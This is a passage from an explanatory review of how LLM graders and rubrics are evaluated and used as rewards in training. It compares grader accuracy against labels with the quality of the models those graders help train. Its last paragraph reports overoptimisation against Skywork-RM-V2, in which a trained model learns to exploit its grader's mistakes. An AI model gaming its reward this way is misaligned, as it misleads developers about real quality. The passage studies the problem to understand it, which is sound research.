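If 5% of labels are wrong, every measured gain in percentage points shrinks by a tenth. A weak grader's improvement from 60% to 70% is measured as 59% to 68%, and a strong grader's improvement from 95% to 99% is measured as 90.5% to 94.1%.

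On other scales, such as the share of errors removed, label errors reduce the strong grader's measured gain much more than the weak grader's. The strong grader removed 80% of its errors but appears to have removed only 38%, while the weak grader removed 25% and appears to have removed 22%. Label errors can therefore make a strong grader's gain look small just when it gets nearly every item right.

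### Labels that come from models

When a model writes the labels, its errors are systematic, and a grader that shares them will look more accurate than it is. Xie and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o and had a person check 600 of them. The person agreed with 90.9% on a measure that gives essential criteria more weight, and disagreed mostly on loose criteria such as clarity and completeness. On the same measure, probes on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time. Gains beyond that level may show only that a grader has become better at imitating GPT-4o.

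Labels from the graders' own consensus raise a different problem. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 60 graders were unanimous on 429 of the 600 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. In both cases the majority verdict became the true label. This alone guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 90%, whether or not the majority was right:

(429 + 0.9 × 124) / 600 = 90.1%.

Consensus labels can also penalise the best grader. The study used each of its ten models in six of its 60 graders. If one model judged an answer correctly in all six and the other nine were always wrong, exactly 90% of the graders would agree on the wrong verdict, and the study would count six errors against the only model that was right. This should be rare here because every grader was given the verified answer, but it would be more likely on tasks without one.

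### Agreement with labels and usefulness in training

Developers also use graders to train other models. The model in training writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average score of all the answers to that question. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that question.

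This makes ties a problem. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gives the example of eight answers, six scoring 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, which leaves 15 of the 28 possible pairs tied. The study compared yes/no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Training on them produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance. With gpt-oss-20b as the grader, ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than its yes/no verdicts in all four settings tested. The accuracy labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, one of them gpt-oss-120b.

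The order of verdict and explanation also mattered. With Qwen2.5-3B, the weaker of the two graders, putting the verdict before the explanation produced the best trained model or tied for best in all eight comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b, this order was best or tied for best in four. A weak grader may write a faulty explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict, so asking it to reason first does not always help.

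Xie and colleagues used probes on four sizes of Qwen3 to train a 4-billion-parameter model on science questions. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions and to write the rubrics for grading its answers. A separate Qwen3 grader, kept fixed during training, applied the rubrics. The table shows each grader's agreement with the labels alongside the score of the model it helped to train.

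| Qwen3 grader | Xie: agreement (macro-F1) | Xie: trained model's score | Li: accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Li: trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14B | – | – | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32B | – | – | 66.5% | 67.7% |

In both studies the 1.7-billion-parameter grader trained the best model, although larger graders agreed better with the labels.

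Xie and colleagues suggest that their result arose because the 8-billion-parameter probe gave the model little to learn from. In the eight groups of answers they examined for each grader, it gave nearly the same high score to every answer in a group, while the smaller probe's scores varied more. The final test had only 100 questions, so the gap between the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter probes may be due to chance, but the gap between the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter probes is probably real.

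In the EVOLM study, the small grader's lead depends on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, out of the 12 in the trained models' averages. Without those two, the averages all fall between 66.7% and 67.9%, and the 32-billion-parameter grader is slightly ahead of the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The results are better evidence that agreement hardly mattered than that a small grader is best.

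The rubrics may explain why a small grader was enough. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's rubric listed five general steps to check. The trained model's rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144, which a small grader can check without solving the problem. Li and colleagues also suggest that larger graders handle vague criteria better, which puts less pressure on the rubric-writing model to learn to write precise ones.

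The trained rubrics helped the larger Qwen3 grader more than the smaller one, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 22.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They helped graders from other families much less, raising accuracy by 3.4 points for OLMo-3-7B and lowering it by 1.4 points for Mistral-7B.

Skywork-RM-V2, a model trained to score answers directly without a written rubric, showed the widest gap between agreement and usefulness. It was right on 86.4% of RewardBench 2, far more than any Qwen3 grader, but the model trained on its scores averaged only 59.7%, the lowest result in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes.
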